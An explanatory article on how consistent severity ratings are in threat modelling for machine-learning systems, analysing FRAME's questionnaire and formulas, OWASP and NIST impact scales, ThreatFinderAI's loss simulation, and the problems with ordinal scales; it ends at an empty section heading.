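# The consistency of questionnaire-based severity ratings in threat modelling for machine learning

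## What is a severity rating, and why does a threat model need one?

A severity rating is a person's judgement of how bad the harm would be if an attacker carried out a particular threat against a system. Security teams collect these ratings during threat modelling, the systematic process of working out how an attacker could harm a system and which threats to treat first. The person giving the rating, called the assessor, may be a security specialist, a developer, or the system's owner. They usually choose a level on a short ordered scale, such as "Very Low" to "Very High". Teams then use the ratings, generally together with an estimate of how easy or likely each attack is, to rank the threats and decide how to allocate money and working hours.

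Threat modelling was developed for ordinary software. Security teams now apply it to machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data and so give attackers more to tamper with. If two competent assessors would assign different severity levels to the same threat, the ranking of threats depends partly on who filled in the questionnaire.

### Where rating comes into threat modelling

In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners reduce threat modelling to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did the job well enough. Ranking is part of the third question, because a team with more threats than it has the budget to address must rank them. In *Threat Modeling*, Shostack lists the ability to prioritise security issues among the benefits of the exercise.

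Mauri and Damiani give a more detailed sequence in *STRIDE-AI*, which adapts STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of threat types, to machine learning. The analyst states the security properties the system should have, surveys its assets and their connections, selects the assets that matter, lists the threats to each, and checks whether known attacks show the system to be vulnerable. The analyst assigns a risk level to each threat only after these steps.

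By that stage the list can be long. Mauri and Damiani mention that the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning found 78 risks in a generic machine-learning system and drew up a top ten from them. Treating every risk is rarely an option, because defences cost money and have other drawbacks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that training a model on manipulated inputs, so that it learns to resist them, usually makes it less accurate on ordinary ones.

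### Impact, severity, feasibility, likelihood and risk

Impact is the harm done to the system, its owner or others if someone carries out the threat. A severity rating is an assessor's judgement of how large that harm would be. The assessor assumes that the attack succeeds, so they may rate a threat "Very High" even if they think it will probably never happen.

Feasibility is how easily a given attacker could carry out an attack on a particular system. It depends on the attacker's access and knowledge and on the system's defences. Likelihood is the chance that somebody will carry out the attack within a given period. An attack can be feasible but unlikely if nobody has a motive to carry it out.

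The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes risk as typically a function of an event's adverse impacts and the likelihood that it will occur. For example, an attack that would cost $1,000,000 and has a 1% chance of happening this year has an expected loss of $10,000. An attack that would cost $20,000 and has a 50% chance has the same expected loss, though its impact is one-fiftieth as large. A risk score combines impact and likelihood into one number, often using levels instead of dollars and percentages. Some questionnaires ask about the two separately. In *FRAME* (2025), a risk assessment for attacks on machine learning, system owners answer some questions about conditions that affect feasibility and others about the severity of each impact.

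Published methods use "severity" in different senses. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, define risk partly by the severity of the outcome, so for them severity concerns harm alone. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, turns fixed multiple-choice answers about a software flaw into a score from 0 to 10. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), published by FIRST, which maintains the system, states that the Base score, its core component, measures severity and not risk. That score combines impact with exploitability, so a flaw that is easier to attack can be rated more severe even if the harm is the same. Mauri and Damiani likewise describe DREAD as a method for assessing the severity of threats, although only two of its five categories (damage potential and affected users) concern harm. The others are reproducibility, exploitability and discoverability. Below, "severity" means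 the size of the harm unless stated otherwise.

### Four families of attack

Most of the machine-learning threats that assessors rate belong to a few families, which Vassilev and colleagues define in their taxonomy.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it, often with a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers have made a road-sign classifier misclassify signs by putting black and white stickers on them.

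In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, or with the model's internal parameters. The resulting model may perform worse in general, or fail only on inputs the attacker has chosen.

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means sending queries to a model and using the answers to learn its inner workings or build a working copy. Attackers often use it to prepare other attacks, since knowing the model helps them design stronger ones.

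Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. That can be a breach in itself. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

These attacks do different kinds of harm, but an assessor has to rate them all on one scale. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners why they considered each attack relevant or irrelevant. Those who considered membership inference relevant mostly wrote about data breaches. Those who considered model stealing relevant wrote about intellectual property and competitors' profits, and those who considered evasion relevant wrote about the model's performance. The nature of the attacks doesn't determine how many leaked medical records are as severe as one copied model.

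### One fraud detector, two ratings

Severity ratings are hard to compare even when the harm is purely financial. For example, a bank might use a machine-learning model to block fraudulent card payments, and an attacker might craft transactions that the model accepts as genuine, which is called evasion. On the bank's questionnaire, assessors rate how severe the impact would be if an attacker fooled the fraud detector. One assessor might answer "High" because money is lost, while another answers "Low" because the bank caps the size of each payment and refunds the customer.

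Both answers can be reasonable. In an invented example, the attacker gets 40 payments a week past the model, and the cap limits each one to $500. Without the cap, the average payment would be $3,000.

| Whose loss | Time span | Safeguards assumed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cardholder who gets a refund | Any | Cap and refund | $0 |
| The bank | One week | Cap and refund | $20,000 |
| The bank | One year | Cap and refund | $1,040,000 |
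| The bank | One year | Refund only | $6,240,000 |

Every row describes the same attack. The refund moves the loss from the cardholder to the bank without removing it, and the cap limits each payment without limiting how many the attacker makes. An assessor who pictures a customer, or a single week with the safeguards working, has grounds for "Low". One who pictures the bank's accounts after a year has grounds for "High". The questionnaire left open who the victim is, how long the attack goes on and whether to count the existing safeguards, so each assessor filled the gaps privately and answered a different question. The two could argue at length about the word "High" before noticing this. (They might also differ over which level $1,040,000 deserves, since levels have an order but no fixed distance between them.)

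CVSS settles one of these matters by requiring the Base score to assume a reasonable worst case in an environment without mitigations. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* explains that a separate group of answers then accounts for the controls a particular organisation has in place and how important the affected system is to it.

Grosse and colleagues' survey suggests that practitioners bring such unstated circumstances to a question. The researchers described each attack in two sentences and asked respondents to rate its relevance on a four-level scale. The most common reason for calling poisoning irrelevant was that outsiders could not reach the training data (14 replies). Others mentioned people who check the data, or other defences. Respondents who called it relevant wrote about attackers in their own line of business, wrong decisions and, in three replies, financial loss. The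 answers show that feasibility, safeguards and harm all enter into one rating when the question does not separate them. They do not measure disagreement about a single threat, because the respondents had different systems in mind.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

The two assessors at the bank illustrate inconsistency between assessors. Researchers use the term "inter-rater agreement" for how closely different people's ratings of the same items match.

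One assessor can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose she rates the fraud threat "High" in March and "Low" in September, though neither the system nor her information has changed. Her intra-rater agreement, the match between her own ratings on two occasions, is then poor. If the bank had introduced its payment cap in June, the lower rating would be a sensible update, not an inconsistency.

Scoring methods can disagree even when the assessor's beliefs stay fixed. Suppose she rates the fraud attack 3 out of 10 for damage but 9 in each of DREAD's other four categories. A question about damage alone puts the threat near the bottom, while a plain average of the five ratings is 7.8, which puts it near the top. The methods combine different things under one name, so better training or a better memory would not close the gap. Mauri and Damiani report a more familiar complaint about DREAD, that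 its ratings are subjective and so lead to inconsistent results. For that reason it is no longer recommended for use on its own, though they still used it for a quick first assessment in their case study.

### Consistency and accuracy

A rating is accurate if it matches the harm that the attack does or would do. Consistent ratings can still be inaccurate. If both assessors had answered "Low" because they wrongly believed that the cap applied to the attacker's total takings, they would have agreed and both been wrong. Disagreement shows that at least one answer is wrong, provided that the question fixes the victim, the time span and the safeguards, and that the levels have a shared meaning.

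Occasionally the right answer is known in advance. The survey by Grosse and colleagues included a made-up attack in which a pattern in the training data would delete the model after training. Respondents rated it clearly less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern.

Checking the accuracy of severity ratings for real threats requires records of actual attacks and the harm they caused, and such records are scarce. In Grosse and colleagues' sample, 24 of the 139 practitioners said that they had seen someone circumvent an AI system, but only five described attacks on machine learning itself, three of evasion and two of poisoning. Two of the evasion cases concerned self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The survey is several years old and incidents have accumulated since, but in 2025 Vassilev and colleagues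 still noted that many evasion attacks had been demonstrated only in research settings. In one real case they describe, a man in New Jersey wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face-recognition service as part of a US$2.5 million unemployment fraud. That figure covers the whole scheme, and it is unclear how much of it to attribute to the fooled model.

The AI Incident Database is larger, but it covers failures, misuses and harms of AI in general, with or without an attacker. It held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

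*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) is the most direct attempt to check expert judgement against recorded incidents. It compares two rankings of 20 candidate risks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. About 29 practitioners produced one ranking for the security community OWASP, and the other was derived from 6,639 public records. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a weighted kappa of 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The experts ranked prompt injection (slipping hostile instructions into the text that a model reads) first, but it came twelfth in the ranking derived from public records.

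The incident data are not enough to conclude that the experts were wrong. Lambros and Wilson, two members of the OWASP working group who call their analysis exploratory, counted incidents rather than losses, so a rare but very damaging attack would rank low in their data. About 95% of the records came from databases of software vulnerabilities, where an entry can describe a flaw that never caused any loss. They also suggest that prompt injection leaves few public traces partly because developers actively guard against it, which would lower its count. For data and model poisoning, the records did not allow a reliable estimate even of frequency, so its place in the final blend of votes and data depends on the expert vote alone.

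## How does a questionnaire turn answers into a ranking of threats?

In a questionnaire-based method, an assessor answers a set of questions, and each possible answer has a number. A formula combines the numbers for the chosen answers into a risk score for each threat, and the threats are ranked by score. The worked examples below follow *FRAME*, a method developed by Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai at Ben-Gurion University, because they print their whole questionnaire and their formulas. They do not print the numbers for the answers, so the examples use invented ones.

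### One owner, one attacker

The assessor in FRAME is the system's owner, who knows how the system works but needs no expertise in attacks on machine learning. Before answering, the owner chooses one threat actor, such as an employee, a customer or an outside attacker. One of the paper's six systems is a model that scores product reviews on a shopping site, where high-scoring reviews appear first and influence what people buy. The threat actor for that system poses as an ordinary buyer and submits reviews.

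Choosing which attacker to consider is a judgement that affects the ranking. A fake buyer can easily submit reviews but knows little about the model's design. An employee might know the design and have access to the training data, so the owner would answer many of the questions differently. An owner who worries about both has to fill in the questionnaire twice.

Eleven of the 33 questions concern the severity of possible impacts, eighteen concern conditions that make attacks easier or harder, and four record basic facts such as the type of data the model uses.

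### Eleven questions about severity

The severity questions cover three security properties: integrity (the model's outputs are correct), privacy (its data and design stay secret) and availability (it keeps working at a reasonable cost).

| Property | Impacts that the owner rates |
|---|---|
| Integrity | Wrong outputs for inputs the attacker picks; wrong outputs whenever a hidden trigger appears; wrong outputs for one group of inputs |
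| Privacy | Discovery that a record was in the training data; discovery of the data's general properties; leak of the training data; copying of the model |
| Availability | Excessive computing for all inputs; excessive computing for particular inputs; excessive computing during training; wrong outputs for every input |

For each impact, the owner ticks one of five levels, from "Very High" to "Very Low". The levels are named but not described, so the owner of the review model has to decide questions such as whose harm to count and over what period, as did the two assessors of the bank's fraud detector.

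The owner rates impacts rather than attacks. With advice from specialists, Shapira and colleagues listed nearly 80 attack variants in advance, which differ in details such as whether the attacker can see the model's internals, and linked each one to the impacts it causes. Because of these links, the owner does not have to judge each variant separately, but one answer can affect much of the list. For example, the question about hidden triggers feeds into the scores of 18 variants, so an owner who answers it one level too high raises all 18 scores.

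### Rewording the questions

Shapira and colleagues use ChatGPT to rewrite the questions for each system, based on a description from its owner. Most of the severity questions begin "How severe would the impact be if", and the table gives the rest of the question about copying the model.

| | General version | Version for the review model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "an attacker extracted enough information to replicate your model?" | "an attacker were able to create a copy of the feedback scoring model" |
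| Example in the question | An attacker recreates the model for commercial gain | An attacker uses the copy to simulate the scores their reviews would get |

The customised version is easier to picture, but it changes the example harm from lost business to manipulated reviews. An owner whose model is commercially valuable but hard to manipulate could reasonably answer "High" to the general version and "Low" to the customised one. The customised example also overlaps with the question about wrong outputs for inputs the attacker picks, so the owner may count the same harm twice.

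Shapira and colleagues expect the customised wording to make answers more accurate and consistent, but they report no comparison of people's answers to the two versions.

### From feasibility answers to a likelihood

Some of the eighteen feasibility questions ask for an opinion, such as how easy it would be for the threat actor to compromise the training data, on a scale from "Very Easy" to "Very Hard". Others ask for facts: how often the team retrains the model, or what feedback its users see. FRAME converts each answer to a number between 0 and 1, and for each attack it multiplies the numbers for the conditions on which that attack depends:

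Feasibility = Score(condition 1) × Score(condition 2) × …

No score exceeds 1, so each extra condition can lower the result but never raise it. FRAME then multiplies the result by another score for how easily the actor can trigger the attack. It does this separately for digital attacks, such as uploading a file, and physical ones, such as placing an object in front of a camera.

In an invented example, a system checks people's identity from photographs, which they can upload or have taken at a counter. An evasion attack depends on two general conditions, both scored 0.5, and the digital trigger also scores 0.5. The attack's digital feasibility is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

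The next step puts this number on a logarithmic scale and compares it with the other attacks on the same system:

Normalised feasibility = (log of this attack's feasibility − lowest log) ÷ (highest log − lowest log)

FRAME adds a tiny constant before taking the logarithm so that it can handle a feasibility of zero. Suppose the easiest digital attack has a feasibility of 1/2 and the hardest 1/128. The evasion attack, at 1/8, is four doublings above the hardest attack, while the easiest is six doublings above the hardest. The evasion attack's normalised feasibility is therefore 4/6, or about 0.67, although its original feasibility was only a quarter of the easiest attack's.

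This step makes feasibility relative. If better defences halved the feasibility of every attack, the normalised values would barely change, and the easiest attack would still get 1. The final scores therefore cannot show that a system has become safer overall, or that one system is safer than another. For the same reason, an owner who fills in the questionnaire for two threat actors cannot simply merge the two lists.

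FRAME also needs a success rate for each attack, which it takes from a dataset of published experiments. If the dataset contains an exact match for the attack and system, FRAME uses only that. Otherwise it averages the inexact matches, giving closer ones more weight. In the identity-check example, if close matches had an average success rate of 80% and a weight of 3, and looser matches had 60% and a weight of 1, the result would be 75%.

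The owner doesn't influence this number, but it still contains some error. Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract the success rates from academic papers. When they checked 50 random records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, so a text system such as the review model may have to rely on looser matches.

The likelihood of a digital attack is its normalised feasibility times its success rate, here 4/6 × 0.75 = 0.5. FRAME combines the digital and physical versions as follows:

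Likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)

If the physical version has a likelihood of 0.2, the overall figure is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. This "likelihood" applies only if somebody attempts the attack, because the questionnaire has no question about whether the threat actor has a reason to try.

Finally, FRAME removes attacks that the answers rule out. If the model outputs only its decisions, for instance, any attack that needs its confidence scores gets a risk score of zero.

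### A formula that conflicts with its explanation

The severity answers enter through the impact formula. *FRAME* prints it as:

Impact = (1 − Score(impact 1)) × (1 − Score(impact 2)) × …

The printed formula gives a lower result when impacts are more numerous or more severe, although the accompanying text states that the result increases with both. A single impact scored 0.75 gives 0.25, while a milder one scored 0.5 gives 0.5. If "Very High" counts as 1, the worst possible answer gives an impact of zero and puts the attack at the bottom of the list.

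The likely explanation is that a "1 −" is missing from the front. The reading that fits the text is:

Impact = 1 − (1 − Score(impact 1)) × (1 − Score(impact 2)) × …

This has the same form as the paper's formula for combining digital and physical likelihoods, and the calculations below use it. For an attack with only one impact, it simply returns the owner's answer. The last step is:

Risk score = 10 × likelihood × impact

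The paper gives the range of the answers, 0 to 1, but not the number for each level. One evasion attack, in which the attacker keeps submitting variations and watches the model's decisions, scores 7.48 in two of the six systems and exactly 0.8 times that, 5.984, in two others. Since this attack has a single impact, coding "Very High" as 1 and "High" as 0.8 would produce that ratio if the likelihoods were equal. Different likelihoods could also produce it, so the coding remains uncertain.

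### How much one level changes

Suppose the five levels have the codes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The table shows the risk score for the attack on the identity check, whose likelihood is 0.6.

| Severity answer | Illustrative code | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Very High | 1 | 6.0 |
| High | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Low | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Very Low | 0 | 0 |

Suppose another threat to the same system scores 3.6. If the owner answers "High", the evasion attack scores 4.5 and ranks above it. If the owner answers "Medium", the evasion attack scores 3.0 and ranks below it. The attack, the defences and the published success rates are the same in both cases.

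To lower the score from 4.5 to 3.0 without touching the severity answer, the likelihood would have to fall from 0.6 to 0.4. That would take a real change in the system or in the evidence about the attack, whereas the severity answer can change with the owner's mood. (The multiplication also treats the steps between levels as equal, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee.)

FRAME links most attacks to one impact, but it links the reconstruction of training data to two, and poisoning that damages the model's general performance to three: excessive computing for all inputs, excessive computing during training, and wrong outputs for every input. If the owner rates all three "Medium", the combined impact is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.875. An attack with a single "High" impact scores 0.75, so at equal likelihood the poisoning attack ranks higher. The formula gives this ranking whether or not the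 owner thinks three moderate harms outweigh one serious harm.

A "Very High" coded as 1 has a stronger effect. If the owner gives that answer for wrong outputs on every input, one of the factors becomes 1 − 1 = 0, so the product is 0 and the impact is 1. Two owners who both give that answer could therefore disagree completely about computing costs and still give the poisoning attack the same score.

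Once the top answer drops to "High", the other two answers affect the impact again. It falls from 1 to 0.75 if both are "Very Low", but only to 0.984 if both are "High". A one-level disagreement on one question can therefore change a threat's impact a lot or hardly at all, depending on the other answers.

### The ranking for the review model

For the model that scores product reviews, *FRAME* gives these five attacks the highest scores:

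| Attack | Severity question behind it | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion by submitting varied reviews and watching where they appear | Wrong outputs for inputs the attacker picks | 5.984 |
| Evasion with reviews first tuned on a substitute model | Wrong outputs for inputs the attacker picks | 5.593 |
| Slowing the model with reviews tuned by measuring delays | Excessive computing for particular inputs | 2.849 |
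| Slowing the model with reviews tuned on a substitute model | Excessive computing for particular inputs | 2.737 |
| Copying the model | Copying of the model | 2.682 |

(One figure in the paper attaches these scores to the attacks in a different order. The table follows the text, which agrees with a later figure.)

The two evasion attacks depend on the same severity answer, so only their likelihoods determine which ranks higher. Their lead over the other threats is fairly robust. If "High" were coded as 0.8 and "Medium" as 0.6, changing that answer from "High" to "Medium" would still leave the two attacks with scores of about 4.49 and 4.19.

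The next three places could change much more easily. If the owner had rated model copying one level higher, its score would have risen by at least 25%, to 3.35 or more, moving it from fifth place to third. This holds whether the codes run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 or from 0.2 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The example in the model copying question changed from commercial gain to simulated review scores, so the rewording alone might be enough to reorder the list.

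The owners of the review model considered slowdowns less serious because users or administrators would soon notice and deal with them. This judgement depends on how long the harm lasts and how well people respond, neither of which the severity question specifies. An owner with less confidence in the administrators could rate the same attack higher.

Shapira and colleagues also show how to update the ranking after adding a defence. They multiply the old risk score by the attack's success rate against the defence. For adversarial retraining, which trains the model on manipulated inputs, the evasion scores fall to 1.795 and 1.678, and the slowdown attacks take the top two places.

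This rule overstates a defence's benefit, because the old score already includes the attack's original success rate. Suppose a purely digital attack has a score of 6.0 and an original success rate of 75%. If the defence cuts the success rate to 30%, the score should fall to 6.0 × 30/75 = 2.4, but the published rule gives 6.0 × 0.3 = 1.8.

### Asking about practices instead of severity

Not every security questionnaire is designed to rank threats. *A security self-assessment questionnaire for machine learning-based systems* (Patel, 2021) presents three questionnaires from the security company F-Secure. They are meant to raise awareness of attacks on machine learning, help people assess their own systems, spread good practices and collect data on general trends. Patel describes no formula for turning the answers into a risk score.

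The questionnaire closest to FRAME's severity questions is *Risk and Impact Assessments*, which has 15 questions. Most of the general ones ask whether the organisation has carried out a threat analysis, identified possible damage from various attacks, or defined metrics or levels for its risks. The others concern particular attacks. For model stealing, one asks whether the model has a business value that requires secrecy. For attacks on training data, another asks whether the data contain sensitive information.

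A question about past practice is easier to answer consistently than one about severity, because two employees can each check whether a threat analysis exists, but it provides less information for ranking threats. In several questions, respondents select every kind of damage that applies. Their answers show which kinds are possible, but not how bad each would be. An organisation that has defined its own risk levels can answer "yes" to the question about them, but the questionnaire does not help it assign threats to those levels.

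F-Secure also divides the work differently. *Risk and Impact Assessments* is for upper management, the head of information security, or legal and risk staff. *Attack surface and vulnerabilities of the ML system* has 24 questions for data scientists and engineers, such as where the training data come from and whether outsiders can change the labels. *Security of the Machine Learning System* has 16 questions for data scientists, data engineers or security experts, covering threat assessment and defences.

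In FRAME, by contrast, the same technically knowledgeable owner answers both the technical questions and the severity questions. A developer may know what feedback a model returns to its users but have little idea how much a leak of customer data would harm the company. Splitting the questionnaire between people gives each question to someone better placed to answer it, but the organisation must then combine the answers itself.

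### Asking for losses in money

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) replaces severity levels with estimates of financial loss. In its tool, ThreatFinderAI, the user names the most important asset and the security property it needs, then draws a diagram of the system. The tool recognises the assets in the diagram, searches existing catalogues of attacks for threats to them, and suggests controls. The user decides which threats and controls are relevant.

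The user then estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls. For each business impact, such as a fine, an expert gives:

- the lowest and highest loss from one event, with a confidence level
- the lowest and highest number of events, with a confidence level

ThreatFinderAI models the losses with a log-normal distribution, which allows for occasional very large losses, and the number of events with a Poisson distribution, a standard way to model counts. It draws from both distributions 100,000 times and reports three loss figures. A fifth of the simulated losses fall below the "optimistic" figure, half below the "expected" figure and four-fifths below the "pessimistic" one.

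In a case study, a legal advisory firm considered using a large language model to draft objection letters. It examined two risks. A leak of personal data could lead to fines and lost customers, and copyrighted text in a letter could lead to a legal dispute. The estimates cover ten years, and all amounts are in Swiss francs.

| Impact | Number of events | Loss per event | Optimistic total | Expected total | Pessimistic total |
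|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0–2 | 10,000–100,000 | 69,162 | 139,647 | 233,629 |
| Lost customers | 0–5 | 100,000–500,000 | 1,177,150 | 1,822,151 | 2,667,088 |
| Legal dispute | 0–1 | 200,000–300,000 | 0 | 292,027 | 582,141 |

Lost customers rank first on every measure, with an expected loss about 13 times that of a fine. A legal dispute ranks below a fine in the optimistic case and above it in the others, so the user still has to decide which case matters most.

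These questions specify much of what a severity level leaves open. The victim is the firm, the period is ten years, and the estimates assume that the controls are in place. An answer of 500,000 francs also means the same amount to every reader. But the expert has to know far more to give a good answer than to choose a severity level. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove such estimates correct, because data on AI risks are lacking.

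The simulation can also produce a total higher than the expert's estimates imply. In all three rows, the pessimistic total exceeds the highest number of events multiplied by the highest loss per event. For example, five lost customers at 500,000 francs each would cost 2,500,000, but the pessimistic figure is 2,667,088. A Poisson distribution is defined by its average, and the paper does not explain how the tool derives that average from the expert's range and confidence level. An expert would struggle to predict how changing the range would affect the total.

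The firm also made important judgements before anybody estimated a loss. It chose the confidentiality of customer data as its main goal, partly because an adviser would check every letter for mistakes and staff could still write letters by hand if the system failed. The tool then displayed four of the ten assets it had found. The simulation did not include threats to the accuracy of the letters. If the advisers began checking carelessly, those threats might belong in the ranking, but a reader could not tell this from the estimates in the table.

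### Judgements left to the assessor

The three designs place the assessor's judgement at different points.

| Design | Decided in advance | Left to the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| FRAME | The list of attacks, the impacts of each attack, the success rates and the formulas | Which attacker to consider, how easy some steps are, and what level of severity each impact deserves |
| F-Secure's questionnaires | The topics and questions | Which kinds of damage are possible, how severe they are, and how to rank them |
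| ThreatFinderAI | The catalogues of threats and controls, and the method of simulation | Which asset matters most, which threats to include, how large and frequent the losses are, and how confident to be in the estimates |

FRAME's five levels are the easiest scale for an assessor without figures, but they do not show how far assessors disagree. If two experts estimate the highest loss from the same event at 100,000 and 500,000 francs, they can see that they differ by a factor of five and compare their assumptions. Two owners who answer "Medium" and "High" cannot tell whether they expect different losses or only use the words differently.

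## What does a level such as "High" mean, and what can be calculated from it?

Unless a questionnaire defines "High", each assessor decides what it means, and even under a careful written definition, two different answers can be reasonable. The levels are ordered, so a team can sort threats by severity without further assumptions. However, the distances between levels are not fixed, so to multiply severity by feasibility the team first has to choose numbers for the levels, and that choice can change which threat ranks first.

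### Written definitions of impact levels

FRAME gives the system's owner only the names of the levels. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (Special Publication 800-30, 2012) also gives a description and a code for each level. Its scale covers harm to the organisation, to individuals, to other organisations and to the nation.

| Level | Code | Adverse effect | Example: money | Example: operations |
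|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | 10 | "multiple severe or catastrophic" effects | None given | None given |
| High | 8 | "severe or catastrophic" | "major financial loss" | The organisation cannot perform a primary function |
| Moderate | 5 | "serious" | "significant financial loss" | Primary functions continue but are significantly less effective |
| Low | 2 | "limited" | "minor financial loss" | Primary functions continue but are noticeably less effective |
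| Very Low | 0 | "negligible" | None given | None given |

Some of these boundaries are fairly firm. An attack that kills someone is at least "High", because the guide lists loss of life there and excludes it from "Moderate". The boundaries for money are much looser. The bank discussed earlier loses $1,040,000 a year to an attacker who fools its fraud detector. It still processes payments, which points to "Moderate" or below. But the guide gives no amounts, so an assessor could call the loss minor, significant or major. The guide's examples are alternatives, so an assessor who calls the loss major can answer "High" even though the bank's operations hardly suffer.

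The top two levels differ in the number of severe effects, so the choice between them can depend on how an assessor counts those effects. Suppose an attacker extracts customer records from a model, and the company faces a ruinous lawsuit and loses many of its customers. An assessor who treats these as one severe effect answers "High", while a colleague who counts them separately answers "Very High", although both expect the same events.

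NIST warns in its guide that experts who rely on their own experience could reach significantly different results without clear definitions or meaningful examples. It offers the scale as a starting point for organisations to adapt, so the bank could replace "major" with a sum of money. It also tells assessors to state the time period, which the level descriptions omit.

OWASP takes a different approach in its Risk Rating Methodology. Instead of choosing one overall level, the assessor scores several kinds of harm. Four of them concern the business:

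| Harm | Options and scores |
|---|---|
| Financial damage | Costs less than fixing the flaw (1), "minor effect on annual profit" (3), "significant effect" on it (7), "bankruptcy" (9) |
| Reputation damage | Minimal (1), loss of major customers (4), loss of goodwill (5), damage to the brand (9) |
| Non-compliance | Minor violation (2), clear violation (5), high-profile violation (7) |
| Privacy violation | One individual (3), hundreds of people (5), thousands (7), millions (9) |

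The assessor can average the scores. An average below 3 is LOW, from 3 to below 6 is MEDIUM, and 6 or more is HIGH.

These options are more specific than a bare "High". Bankruptcy is a recognisable event, and two assessors can compare their estimates of how many people a leak would affect. Because financial damage is scored relative to profit, the same loss can properly receive different scores at a small firm and a large bank. But within one firm, the line between a minor and a significant effect on profit is still a matter of opinion. If the other three harms get their lowest listed scores, moving financial damage from "minor" to "significant" raises the average from 2.25 to 3.25, and the impact from LOW to MEDIUM.

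The privacy options have gaps. An assessor who expects a leak of 200,000 records has to choose between "thousands" and "millions" or invent a score in between. OWASP's worked example includes unlisted scores of this kind, such as a 2 for reputation damage. The counts also don't reflect what the leak reveals, so a thousand email addresses and a thousand psychiatric records fall under the same option.

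Averaging the scores involves a judgement about what "HIGH" means. An attack that bankrupts a company and ruins its brand, but involves only a minor violation and one person's data, scores (9 + 9 + 2 + 3) ÷ 4 = 5.75, which is MEDIUM. A team need not accept this result, because OWASP lets assessors weight the harms or use an informal estimate instead.

The methodology also has a separate set of scores for technical harm, such as how much data an attacker could corrupt. In OWASP's example, the technical average is 7.25 and the business average is 2.25. With a medium likelihood, the overall severity, which combines likelihood and impact, is High using the technical scores and Low using the business scores. OWASP recommends the business scores when the assessor has good information about the business. A developer without that information would use the technical scores, and might report a High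 risk that the finance department considers Low.

Defining levels in money removes much of this ambiguity but makes each level very broad. BCS, the British professional body for computing, notes that financial scales often have tenfold steps, so losses of $12,000 and $95,000 both fall between $10,000 and $99,999. Two assessors who estimated these losses would choose the same level, even though one estimate is about eight times the other.

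### How readers interpret probability words

Psychologists have measured how people interpret words of degree, mostly words for probability. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) studied the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which attaches official meanings to such words. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

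The researchers gave 223 volunteers sentences from the IPCC report and asked what probability each phrase conveyed. The answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even among volunteers who could consult them. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase in the sentence brought the answers closer to the official meanings.

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the work with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Words combined with numbers again worked better than words with a separate table of definitions.

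These experiments concern likelihood, so they bear on severity only by analogy. The volunteers were also interpreting somebody else's words about the climate, whereas an assessor chooses a word to express her own judgement. Still, the experiments give a reason to doubt that a definition in an appendix will settle what "High" means to the people filling in a questionnaire. Severity may be harder to standardise than likelihood, because every probability lies on one scale from 0% to 100%, while no such scale covers lost money, leaked medical records and damaged reputations.

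### Three kinds of measurement scale

Even if every assessor understood "High" in the same way, a formula would still need a number for it. Which calculations make sense depends on what the numbers represent. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens set out the standard distinctions between types of scale in 1946. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) applies them to risk assessment.

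| Scale | What the numbers express | Changes of number that lose nothing | What the scale permits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Sorting, counting, finding the median | School grades |
| Interval | Order and distance | A new unit or a new zero point | Also differences and averages | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, distance and a true zero | A new unit only | Also ratios and products | Weight, money |

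The difference between 10°C and 20°C equals the difference between 20°C and 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit, 10°C and 20°C are 50°F and 68°F, and 68 is not twice 50. A loss of $20,000, however, is twice a loss of $10,000 in any currency, because zero means no loss.

Severity levels are ordinal. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021) defines ordinal data as values with a stated order and nothing more. An assessor who answers "High" says that the harm is worse than "Medium", but not how much worse. A team could code the two levels as 4 and 3 or as 8 and 4, and the answer gives no reason to prefer either coding.

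Any calculation with levels can be tested by changing the coding while keeping the levels in the same order. If the conclusion changes, it came partly from the coding. Products of coded levels often fail this test. The median passes when an odd number of assessors rate a threat. For example, if three assessors answer "Low", "High" and "Very High", the median is "High" under every coding that keeps the order.

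### Two codings, two rankings

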